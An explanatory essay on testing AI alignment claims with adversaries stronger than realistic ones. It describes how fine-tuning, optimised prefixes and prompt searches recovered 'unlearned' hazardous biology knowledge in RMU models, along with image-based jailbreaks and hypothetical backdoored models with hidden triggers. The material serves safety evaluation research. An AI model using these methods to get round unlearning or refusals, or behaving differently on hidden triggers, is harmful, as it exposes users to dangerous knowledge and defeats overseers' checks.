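# When Stronger-than-Realistic Adversaries Are the Right Test for Alignment Claims

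## Alignment claims, attackers and levels of access

An alignment claim is a statement about an AI model's safety that is backed by a test. A company may claim that no prompt will get its chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, or that further training has removed certain dangerous knowledge from the model. Researchers usually test such claims by attacking the model, often with powers that no ordinary user has, such as editing the numbers inside the model, training it further, or building a misbehaving model on purpose. It is not obvious what the results imply about a user who can only type prompts.

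Language models pick up hazardous facts from their training text, and unlearning is extra training meant to remove them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced an unlearning method called RMU. It trains the model so that hazardous text produces large internal signals in a random direction, which the later parts of the model have trouble processing, while harmless text produces nearly the same signals as before. RMU lowered the Zephyr-7B model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and lowered its score on a general-knowledge test by one point.

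Six months later, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reported the effect of training the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B a little more. Before this extra training, the RMU version scored 29.9% on the test, against 64.4% for the original model. Training it on five examples of the text that RMU should have erased raised its score to 62.4%. Training it instead on ten examples of harmless text that didn't overlap with the test raised its score to 61.6%. Ten harmless passages cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions, so most of the knowledge must have been in the model all along. The literature survey in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) reports that researchers have since recovered "forgotten" knowledge in many other ways, including with a single step of training.

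The retraining result by itself shows rather little about a user who can only type, because that user cannot retrain the model. Li and colleagues had in mind a company that keeps its model on its own servers and applies unlearning just before serving it, and they themselves reported that RMU did not withstand retraining in a test on cybersecurity knowledge. The result does give a reason for suspicion, since some prompt might also reach knowledge that is still in the model.

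Other experiments support this suspicion. Łucki and colleagues found a text prefix that raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%. They needed the model's internals to find it, but anyone could type it afterwards. *REBEL* (2026) used only prompts, which a second language model revised over repeated rounds, and reported success rates as high as 93% on 100 of the biology questions. Its target models had undergone other unlearning methods, and a success rate from a repeated search is not comparable with the accuracies above. Still, these experiments bear directly on what a user who can only type prompts could do, which the retraining experiment alone would not have settled.

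### The WMDP-Bio benchmark

The biology test in this case is WMDP-Bio, which much of the research on unlearning relies on. It is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, which is why guessing scores 25%. The evaluator takes the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, so even one that would refuse the question in conversation produces an answer.

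Academics and consultants wrote the questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The questions cover its precursors, neighbours and components, but leave out the most dangerous parts. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions track more dangerous knowledge.

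WMDP still has limits. Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. *Token Buncher* (2025) objects that much of WMDP is benign specialist knowledge, citing a question about the advantages of one method of comparing DNA sequences over another. The Zephyr case shows that a model can score near 25% and still have almost all of the knowledge.

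### From text to output

Following a prompt through the model helps explain what the different attackers do. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. A lookup table replaces each number with an embedding, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines its input with its weights, the numbers set by training. The intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one. Activations last for only one run of the model, whereas the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next until somebody changes them.

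| Stage | What an attacker can do there | Who is in a position to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant text that teaches a hidden behaviour | Anyone whose text ends up in the training set |
| Text and tokens | Write prompts, or search by computer for strings that work (input-space attack) | Every user, though some searches need the weights |
| Embeddings | Replace the vectors with freely optimised ones that match no real token (embedding attack) | Someone running the model on their own machines |
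| Activations | Add or remove signals while the model runs (latent-space attack) | Someone running the model on their own machines |
| Weights | Retrain the model or delete parts of it | The same people, and customers of a provider that sells fine-tuning |
| Output | Change settings such as the randomness of sampling, or ask many times | Every user, within the provider's limits |

A tampering attack is any attack that changes a model's activations or weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, also include embedding attacks. They go beyond prompts because the space of possible text is too large to search fully. There are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour a tester finds by prompting is only a lower bound on the worst that exists.

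Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. At each step, the software measures how badly the model predicts a batch of examples, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. It leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Łucki and colleagues used LoRA to restore the biology knowledge.

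### Four kinds of claim

"No user can get at this knowledge" and "this knowledge is gone" sound alike, and developers move easily between them. They need different tests.

A claim about inputs, such as "no prompt gets this chatbot to explain how to make influenza more transmissible", covers everything a realistic attacker could send. One working prompt refutes the claim, but it stays unproved however many prompts fail, because the tester may have missed one that works.

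A claim of absence, such as "this model no longer has the virology it learned in training", is about what the weights contain, regardless of who is using the model. The strictest version, which Łucki and colleagues call the gold standard of unlearning, is that nobody could distinguish the model from one trained without the material in question. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives a more practical version, in which the model should ideally be unable to show the behaviour even under attacks that try to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, or after a small amount of fine-tuning. Because these conditions include fine-tuning, a fine-tuning attack directly tests a claim of absence.

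Other claims are about a method, such as "This audit would find a hidden goal if the model had one." Testing the audit on a model that may have no hidden goal cannot prove such a claim, so researchers deliberately train a bad behaviour into a model and check whether the method catches or removes it. Such a model is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. The researcher's extra power here is the ability to create the bad behaviour, but it is still an open question whether behaviour created this way resembles behaviour that arises by itself.

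Finally, a claim may give a failure rate, such as "fewer than one conversation in a million ends with the model helping to plan an assault". A single failure does not refute this. The claim is not well defined until someone specifies which conversations count and how common each kind is, and an attacker who searches for failures collects a very unrepresentative sample of those conversations.

In the WMDP case, Li and colleagues wrote that "unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge" a malicious user would need, even after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals). They used the claim that the knowledge is absent to support a claim about what inputs can elicit. The result with the ten harmless passages refutes the claim of absence for RMU on Zephyr-7B. It also removes the best argument for the claim about inputs, but refuting that claim took a working prompt.

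### Levels of access

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. A realistic adversary is limited to what people or circumstances can do to the system as deployed. A relaxed adversary is given powers beyond that, usually to make failures easier to find. Which attacker is realistic depends on the product. If a model is behind a website, the realistic attacker is someone typing prompts, perhaps with the help of a script. If anyone can download the model's weights, realistic attackers also include people who fine-tune it.

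Levels of access usually have colour names. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "black-box" for sending queries and reading outputs, "grey-box" for limited access to internals such as embeddings, some activations or token probabilities, and "white-box" for full access, including fine-tuning.

Other papers define these access levels differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but none of the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative and puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box", together with training data and versions of the model that never refuse. A tester who can fine-tune through a provider's interface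 but never sees the weights doesn't fit neatly into any of these schemes. White-box access includes weights and activations in all of them. For any other kind of access, it is safer to list what the tester could do than to rely on a label.

### Attack success rate

Most attack studies report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge (a person, a keyword search or another language model) counts as having produced the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare these rates when the comparison isn't valid. A rate is meaningful only if researchers specify what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacks start from, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The definition of success must also capture the behaviour of interest, however precise it is. For example,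 researchers could define a harmful answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly, but they would not be measuring harm.

An attack's reported success rate depends as much on how attempts are counted as on the judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts. On a four-way multiple-choice question, an attacker who makes ten independent random guesses and needs only one to be right will "recover" the answer 94% of the time. Two papers can therefore correctly report very different rates for the same model and attack.

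### How an attacker can exceed the realistic

An attacker's strength depends on more than access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) divides an attacker's capability into knowledge, constraints on what it may alter, and computational effort. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) likewise separates what an attacker controls from what it knows. In tests of alignment claims, at least five things can vary, and they don't rise together: access, knowledge of the defence, computing power, the number of attempts, and control over training.

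More access does not guarantee a more effective attack. On an ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct model, which scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, Che and colleagues' best prompt-based attack raised the score to 75% and their best tampering attack raised it to 71%. The gap is small, and this model had not undergone unlearning, so there was little to recover. Tampering did better on all eight unlearned models in the same comparison. A tester who holds the weights can also use prompts, but a test includes only the attacks that somebody ran, and those with the deepest access may not be the most effective.

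Knowledge of the defence can matter more than access. Li and colleagues attacked an RMU model with GCG, a program that uses the model's internals to search for a nonsense string that makes it comply. After 2,500 steps they had only gibberish. Łucki and colleagues had the same kind of access, but they built their search around how RMU works. RMU disrupts the model once it has recognised a hazardous topic, so they put the string before the question, where it could prevent the recognition. That is how they reached 53.9%. (The two experiments used different models and different measures, so the comparison is loose.)

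Tailoring an attack to a defence does not always make it stronger. *RepSelect* (2026), which proposes its own unlearning method, found that an attack adapted to the defence did less damage than plain fine-tuning in every case tried. Security researchers still usually assume the attacker has full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

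With more computing power, an attacker can try more settings. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), some defences slowed the relearning of WMDP-Bio knowledge, but only at small learning rates (the size of each training step), and none prevented it once the attackers had tried enough rates. A tester who had tried only one small rate could have reported that the defence worked. Computing power does not replace skill, though. Schwinn and colleagues noted that, as of early 2025, people writing jailbreaks by hand still outperformed automated attacks.

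Realistic adversaries may well make more attempts than testers do. A popular service receives more prompts in a day than most research teams send in a project. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Control over training is another kind of access. Someone who plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, may never see the model's weights. According to NIST, such attacks generally require influence over both the training data and the later input. A white-box tester who receives the finished model has no influence over its original training data and may not know which phrase to try.

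One attacker is plainly stronger than another only if it matches or exceeds the other in all of these respects. For example, a tester who has the model's weights for five days is not plainly stronger than a million users who can only send prompts but have a year.

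## The argument that surviving a stronger attacker implies surviving a weaker one

The case for testing a model with a relaxed adversary rests on a simple inequality. Let f(a) measure how badly the model fails under an attack a, for instance the probability that it gives working instructions for a nerve agent. Let R be the set of attacks open to the realistic adversary and S the set open to the relaxed one. If every attack in R is also in S, then

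max f(a) over R ≤ max f(a) over S

because the worst attack in R is itself one of the attacks in S. A developer who could show that nothing in S raises the failure probability above 1% would know that no realistic attacker can raise it above 1% either.

The inequality is beyond dispute, but applying it requires three premises. S must contain R, a condition called containment. The tester must know the maximum over S, or at least an upper bound on it. Finally, f must measure the same failure for both attackers.

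### Containment

An attacker who can choose any input embeddings can reproduce every text prompt of the same length. A 20-token prompt reaches the model as 20 vectors from the embedding table, and the attacker can choose those same vectors. Restricting the attack can easily make this untrue. An attacker who can move the vectors only a short distance from those of a given prompt cannot reproduce most other prompts. An attacker who adds 20 freely chosen vectors after a fixed question cannot reproduce the input of a user who rewords the question or writes 2,000 tokens of misleading context before it.

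Containment can also hold for edits to activations. An attacker who can overwrite every activation at one layer, at every position and for every token the model generates, can paste in the activations that another prompt of the same length would have produced there. The later layers will then compute exactly what they would have computed for that prompt. An attacker who can only add one signal of limited size may not be able to do this.

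Fine-tuning attacks do not include prompting attacks, nor the reverse. Someone running a fine-tuning attack typically changes the weights and then asks plain questions, whereas a user changes only the prompt. If the tester were allowed to retrain for zero steps and then use any prompt, their attacks would technically include all of the user's, but they would have to search through prompts, which retraining was supposed to make unnecessary. Prompting can also be the stronger attack in practice, as it was in Che and colleagues' attacks on an ordinary Llama model. Fine-tuning may still predict what prompts can do, but showing this requires experiments that compare the two.

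Containment doesn't apply directly to model organisms, because a researcher who trains a hidden goal into a model is studying a separate model rather than attacking the one a company will deploy. The nearest equivalent is that if researchers could build every bad disposition that ordinary training might produce, and an audit caught all of them, then the audit would catch whatever ordinary training did produce, but nobody has shown that researchers can build them all.

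### Lower and upper bounds

Even when the stronger attacker can use every attack available to the weaker one, surviving a test against the stronger attacker doesn't guarantee surviving the weaker one, because the tester may not have found the stronger attacker's best attack. The best attack the tester tries may succeed less often than the weaker attacker's best. Suppose the tester's best embedding attack succeeds 5% of the time, the best possible embedding attack would succeed 90% of the time, and the best prompt available to the weaker attacker would succeed 60% of the time. The best possible embedding attack still outperforms the best prompt, but the test has understated the weaker attacker's success rate by a factor of twelve.

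The attacks on RMU followed this pattern. Li and colleagues searched for an attack without success, but Łucki and colleagues later searched on another RMU model and found a prefix that anyone could type.

The same problem appears when the attackers are people. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model to add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier to block continuations in which a character was injured. Contractors tried to write injurious continuations that the classifier would miss, and the team retrained the classifier on the ones they found. Some contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the injury score. The tool needed access to the classifier's internals, but the attacks it helped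 produce were ordinary text.

| Classifier | Average time to find a failure without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training on the failures made new ones about twice as hard to find, but the contractors kept finding them. When the researchers used the tool, they produced more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. So the contractors' results were a lower bound on what people with the same tool could do.

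An upper bound requires an argument that covers every attack at once. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, gave one for small image classifiers, after several years in which new attacks had often defeated published defences. They used a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces a hard maximisation problem with one that allows more solutions but that a computer can solve. The relaxed problem's maximum is at least as high as the original's, so it certifies that no attack of the kind considered can push the error above that value. Their method applied to networks with a single hidden layer. If the relaxed problem allows too many solutions, the certificate may be correct but useless, with an upper bound of 100% error.

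Embedding attacks follow only the first half of this procedure. They enlarge the set of attacks to include continuous vectors because a program can adjust vectors, but not words, in small steps. The enlarged problem is still too hard to solve exactly, so the tester gets only a lower bound on the best embedding attack's success rate, which is itself an upper bound on what prompts can achieve. If the best attack found uses vectors that match no real tokens, its success rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what prompts can achieve.

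### Measuring the same failure

The premise about f is easy to overlook because two tests can use the same name for different things. WMDP-Bio scores a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but a malicious user wants usable text. A model could score 25% on the multiple-choice questions and still write out the right answers when asked differently. Passing the test would then be little evidence that the model withstands a malicious user, however strong the attacker in the test.

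A pass carries over if the test counts as a failure everything that would be a failure in use, even if the two measures differ. Ziegler's team used a stricter measure during training than in the final evaluation. Contractors could submit an injury once the classifier scored it below 0.05, but the final filter blocked anything scoring above about 0.002. An injury that scored 0.03 therefore counted as a successful attack, although the final filter would have blocked it. Because such a test overcounts failures, passing it is stronger evidence that the system would hold up in use, while failing it is weaker evidence that the system would not.

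Some attacks produce the bad output even when the model has no weakness. With enough freedom over the last layer's activations, an attacker can make a model print any text, including text it could never have composed. In this case, called answer-forcing, the content comes from the attacker. Fine-tuning raises a similar worry, since the extra training might teach the model the facts it is claimed to lack. That is why the RMU experiment that used ten harmless passages is more persuasive than the one that used five examples of the hazardous text.

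### What passing and failing imply

Given containment and a common measure of failure, four results are possible.

| Result of the relaxed test | What follows about the realistic attacker |
|---|---|
| A proof that no attack in S works | No realistic attack works |
| A search of S that finds nothing | Nothing certain |
| A search of S that finds an attack outside R | Nothing certain |
| A search of S that finds an attack that is also in R | The realistic attacker can succeed |

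A pass against the stronger attacker implies a pass against the weaker one, but a failure generally doesn't carry over, so the inequality is most useful when a model passes. A pass is much harder to establish than a failure because it requires showing that every attack in S fails. Researchers can almost never show this for a large language model.

A search that finds no weakness can be evidence that none exists, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one if it did exist. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weakness. If the search would detect 90% of such weaknesses, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%, but if it would detect only 20%, the chance falls only to 44%. The tester can estimate the detection rate only by running the same search on control models known to have the weakness. The practical case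 for a relaxed adversary is that its extra access may raise the detection rate, and experiments must test whether it does.

### Relaxed adversarial training

In AI alignment, this argument owes much to Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. He was concerned with models that perform well on average but do something catastrophic on a rare input. An obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developer trains the model not to misbehave on them.

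Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which builds on Christiano's proposal, describes a case that defeats this remedy. A model behaves well until its input contains the two large prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. An adversary could understand this rule perfectly and still be unable to write an input that triggers it, but somebody might publish the primes after the model was in use. Hubinger also considered a model that behaves well until its input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019 nobody knew whether such a proof could exist.

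Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe a dangerous situation without producing it. Such a description, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", is called a pseudo-input. Christiano's two conditions were that it should be easy for the adversary to find a permitted pseudo-input on which the model misbehaves, if any exist, and that it should still be reasonably easy for the model to behave acceptably on all of them.

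These conditions are in tension, since every description added to the set helps the adversary and makes the model's task harder. Some descriptions have to be excluded, such as "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which already specifies the failure. Even a safe model would fail a test that allowed this description, so failing would not be evidence that a model is unsafe.

Hubinger proposed weighing descriptions by how likely they are to come up, instead of sorting them into permitted and forbidden. Let C be the event that the model behaves unacceptably on an input drawn from actual use, and let α be a description that an input may or may not fit. The proposal approximates the probability of C by

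P(C) ≈ max over α of P(α) · P(C | α)

where P(α) is the chance that an input fits the description and P(C | α) is the chance of unacceptable behaviour when it does. If one input in a million fits, and the model misbehaves on half of those, the product is 10^-6 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^-7, or one in two million. Over ten million inputs, this trigger alone would cause about five failures.

Each such product is a lower bound on P(C). Inputs either fit the description or don't, so

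P(C) = P(α) · P(C | α) + P(not α) · P(C | not α)

and the last term cannot be negative. The largest product is therefore a lower bound too. If the model had 100 triggers like this one, with no overlap, the true failure rate would be 5 × 10^-5. An adversary who could describe only one trigger at a time would report a figure 100 times too low.

In a footnote, Hubinger wrote that the approximation is exact if and only if some description covers exactly the inputs on which the model fails. A forum reader objected that the "only if" is wrong. The error in the approximation is the probability of failures outside the best description, so it is zero whenever that description covers all the failures, even if it also covers many other inputs. "Any input" is such a description. Its P(α) is 1 and its P(C | α) is P(C), so the formula is exact, but the tester learns nothing new from it. A useful description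 must cover most of the failures and be narrow enough that failures are common within it.

It is harder to estimate P(C | α) for inputs that nobody can produce. The tester can't run the model on them, so the estimate has to come from examining the model's internals. Hubinger gave this task to an overseer, such as a human who can consult the model. The overseer starts out uncertain and should accept a model only if its workings are clear enough that the overseer would have noticed a problem. This places the burden of proof correctly, because failing to find a problem is evidence only if there is reason to think the search would have found one. The standard is also very demanding. Hubinger thought the most critical condition was that a capable model this transparent exists and can be found, and that the approach was unlikely to work otherwise.

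P(α) has its own difficulties, as another trigger shows. Ziegler and colleagues' paper, quoted in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022), describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves when the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zero bits. A hash is a fixed-length string of bits computed from a text, and those bits are effectively random, so we know that P(α) is 2^-80 without finding an example. The quoted passage suggests that this could occur in a large deployment, which seems to greatly overstate the likelihood. A service with a billion inputs a day would wait about three trillion years on average. With 40 zero bits, the wait would be about three years, and the example would work as a failure that could occur in deployment.

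Even then, the three-year figure assumes that nobody is trying to set off the trigger. A user who knew about the 40-bit trigger could hash around a trillion texts on their own computer and submit the one that fits. P(α) therefore depends on who is using the model and what they want. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies similar reasoning to an AI system that works alongside a helper model. The system is more likely to exploit the helper's weaknesses if the helper provides its training signal, and the likelihood also depends on how much computing power the system has to develop an exploit. When something is optimising against the model, the worst case over R matters more than the average over ordinary use.

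### Comparisons with cryptography and engineering

Cryptographers have long designed for attackers stronger than the ones they expect. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows a system's design. A system that survives this attacker also survives one who doesn't know the design, because the stronger attacker can ignore that knowledge. But the principle also assumes that the key is secret and that the owner can change it if it leaks. A language model has no equivalent of a key, so nothing is secret from someone who can read and edit the weights. No cipher would survive an attacker who had both the design and the key.

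Chosen-ciphertext security is a closer parallel. The attacker can send encrypted messages of their choice to a device that returns them decrypted, and then tries to use the results to decrypt a message meant for someone else. Few real systems return decrypted messages on request, so people often regarded a weakness to this attacker as merely theoretical. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that a much weaker, realistic attacker could also decrypt such a message.

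The attack worked on a common way of using RSA encryption, in which every message starts with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by random padding. Some web servers returned an error if a decrypted message had the wrong format. That gave an attacker one bit of information per attempt, and it was enough:

1. RSA turns a message m into the ciphertext c = m^e mod n, where e and n are public. The attacker intercepts c, picks a number s, and sends the server c · s^e mod n.
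2. The server decrypts this to m · s mod n and checks the format.
3. If the server accepts the format, the attacker knows that m · s mod n starts with 0 and 2. This confines it to a narrow known range, which in turn rules out most values of m.
4. The attacker chooses further values of s, eventually halving the remaining range with each success, until only one value of m is left.

Bleichenbacher estimated that this would take about a million messages for a 1,024-bit key. Trials against a simulated server took between 300,000 and two million. A colleague, Hal Finney, checked three real servers and found that two leaked the necessary information. In *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* (2000), Coron, Joye and colleagues still described active attackers of this kind as "generally viewed as theoretical issues", with Bleichenbacher's attack as the practical exception.

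The episode is a good reason not to dismiss a failure just because the attacker in the test had unrealistic powers, but it doesn't show that realistic attackers can usually reproduce such failures. Bleichenbacher could turn a one-bit leak into a full decryption because multiplying RSA ciphertexts multiplies the messages. No known result connects retraining a model to prompting it in a comparable way. Cryptographers can also often prove a scheme secure against chosen ciphertexts, assuming some mathematical problem is hard, and the next version of the RSA standard adopted a method that resists Bleichenbacher's attack. For language models, there is usually neither a proof of that kind nor a replacement that withstands the stronger attacker.

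Engineers build in a margin too. If a beam must carry ten tonnes, they may design it to carry fifteen, a safety factor of 1.5. This works because load lies on a single scale, and a beam that holds fifteen tonnes will normally hold ten. The engineer can also apply the fifteen tonnes directly, without searching for the worst possible load. But extra strength against weight gives no assurance against corrosion. Attacks on a model have no common scale, so nobody can say how many reworded prompts equal one step of fine-tuning, or whether surviving a hundred steps leaves a safety factor of two or two hundred.

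In the AXRP interview, Ziegler argued for a different kind of margin, in the definition of failure. Ziegler said developers should define the catastrophe they care about narrowly, then train the model to avoid a wider range of outcomes around it. Ziegler regretted that the story experiment had used the wide definition for evaluation too. In a sample of ten successful attacks on the final classifier, the one a researcher rated worst only implied that a character's father had died earlier. With a narrow definition of injury, the team could have distinguished stories that fell only within the margin from stories that contained the failure they were trying to prevent.

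## What makes a stress test predict real failures

Most relaxed tests of language models prove nothing about a realistic attacker, but their results can still be evidence. Doctors rely on similar evidence, and they describe the quality of a test with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. For a stress test, having the disease means the model would fail in real use, and testing positive means it fails the test.

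Suppose a tester examines 100 models, 30 of which would fail in use, and gets these results:

| | Would fail in use | Would not fail in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the test | 28 | 35 | 63 |
| Passes the test | 2 | 35 | 37 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The test caught 28 of the 30 models that would fail in use, a sensitivity of 93%, and passed 35 of the 70 that would not, a specificity of 50%. Before the test, each model had a 30% chance of failing in use. Of the 37 models that passed, two would fail in use, so passing lowers the risk to about 5%. Of the 63 that failed the test, 28 would fail in use, so failing raises the risk only to about 44%, and more than half of the failed tests are false alarms.

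The likelihood ratio combines sensitivity and specificity. It is the probability of a result if the model has the flaw, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't:

LR(fail) = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.933 / 0.5 ≈ 1.87

LR(pass) = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.067 / 0.5 ≈ 0.13

Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. The odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. Failing the test raises them to 0.80, a probability of 44%, and passing lowers them to 0.057, a probability of 5%.

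According to *Likelihood ratios*, a guide to their use in medical practice, a test's likelihood ratios do not depend on how common the disease is. A tester can therefore apply them to groups of models where real failures are rarer or more common, though the conclusions may be very different. If 3% of models would fail in use, a model that fails this test has only a 5.5% risk of failing in use. If 80% would fail in use, a model that passes still has a 35% risk.

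Testers can rarely fill in such a table for real models, because they would have to know which ones fail in use. They can still check four conditions. The test should give different results for different models, a model without the flaw should pass, a model with the flaw should fail, and the stress should cause failures through the same mechanism as real use.

### Saturation

If all 100 models fail a test, the test is saturated. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero, so the likelihood ratio of a failed test is 1, which *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes as having no diagnostic value. Every model's risk stays at 30%, as it would if every model passed.

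In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked four models that accept both pictures and text. These models convert a picture into vectors that enter the language model alongside the token embeddings, so someone who controls the pixels has much of the freedom of an embedding attack. Starting from random noise, a program adjusted the pixels in up to 500 small steps until the model began its answer with a chosen toxic phrase. The attack succeeded every time on all four models.

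Anyone who can upload a picture can use this attack, so the result revealed a real weakness in each model. The success rate didn't distinguish the models, but the average size of the change to the starting image did. It was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others. Measuring how much effort an attack takes can make a saturated test informative again, as long as that effort would also matter to a real attacker. Here it probably wouldn't, because a user can upload any image, and Carlini and colleagues saw no inherent reason to care about the size of the change.

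In 2023, FAR AI knew of no machine learning system that solved a non-trivial problem and had withstood a well-resourced attack. If there were none, testers could already predict that a well-resourced attacker would break any such system. A more useful test would have given the attacker a budget large enough to break some systems but not others.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a model known to lack the flaw. If it fails the test too, failing is not evidence of the flaw.

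An unrestricted attack on an image classifier doesn't meet this condition. The attacker may replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A perfect classifier labels the new picture "dog", and the test counts this as an error because the original picture showed a cat. Researchers nevertheless found unrestricted attacks useful as a check on defences. Schwinn and colleagues explain that no defence can really survive such an attack, so one that appears to must be preventing the attack program from finding its weaknesses. They add that this check is hard to apply to chatbots because automated text attacks often fail even without restrictions.

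The way a test scores answers can also cause false alarms. Carlini and colleagues counted any answer containing a chosen toxic word as a success for the attacker. In one such answer, the chatbot Vicuna swore at the user, said it was joking, and politely offered to help. They found fewer than ten such doubtful cases, so the effect on their results was small.

The right negative control depends on the claim. For embedding attacks, a tester can check whether the same attack also makes the model print random strings. For unlearning, a tester can compare against a model that never saw the data. A claim such as "no prompt elicits this" is harder to control for, because no capable chatbot is known to be immune to every prompt.

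### Positive controls

A positive control is a model known to have the flaw, and a good test should find it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised one for defences of image classifiers. The published evidence for these defences was usually that some attack had failed, so the procedure plants a weakness and checks whether the same attack finds it:

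1. Take an image and a limit on how far the attacker may change it.
2. Make some altered copies well inside the limit and others exactly at the limit.
3. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups of copies apart.
4. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is a successful attack, because the change is allowed and the network gives the copy a different label from the original image.
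5. Run the original attack on the altered network. If it finds nothing, it was too weak to support any claim about the defence.

They also tried a similar number of random changes, to measure how easy the planted weakness was to find by luck.

Of 13 published defences, 11 had relied on an evaluation that failed this control. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the control. In this sample, failing the control was strong evidence that the claimed robustness was false.

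An attack can also pass a control for the wrong reason. Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images. On the altered network the detector may reject very little, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added a reversed version of the control, in which the attack must find an image that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both versions.

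Carlini and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They had tried two programs that search for harmful prompts, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a model trained to avoid toxic text. With 30 tokens to choose, ARCA made Vicuna produce toxic text in 6% to 8% of cases, depending on where the tokens went, and GBDA did so in at most 1%. These low rates could mean either that Vicuna was hard to attack or that the programs were weak.

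To find out, the researchers gave the programs problems known to have solutions. They took text from Wikipedia, placed up to a million token sequences in front of it, and recorded what GPT-2, an older and smaller model, produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it is likely to be a closing bracket. They chose target outputs that only about one sequence in a million would produce. The programs then had to find a sequence that produced the target.

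| Method | Problems solved | Problems solved with ten times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trying sequences by brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% by design, because the researchers used it to find the problems. The other two methods scored low, so their failure against Vicuna was little evidence that Vicuna was robust. However, the scores don't measure what share of Vicuna's weaknesses the methods missed. On GPT-2 itself, ARCA produced toxic text in 67% to 84% of cases, so the artificial problems were probably harder than the real task.

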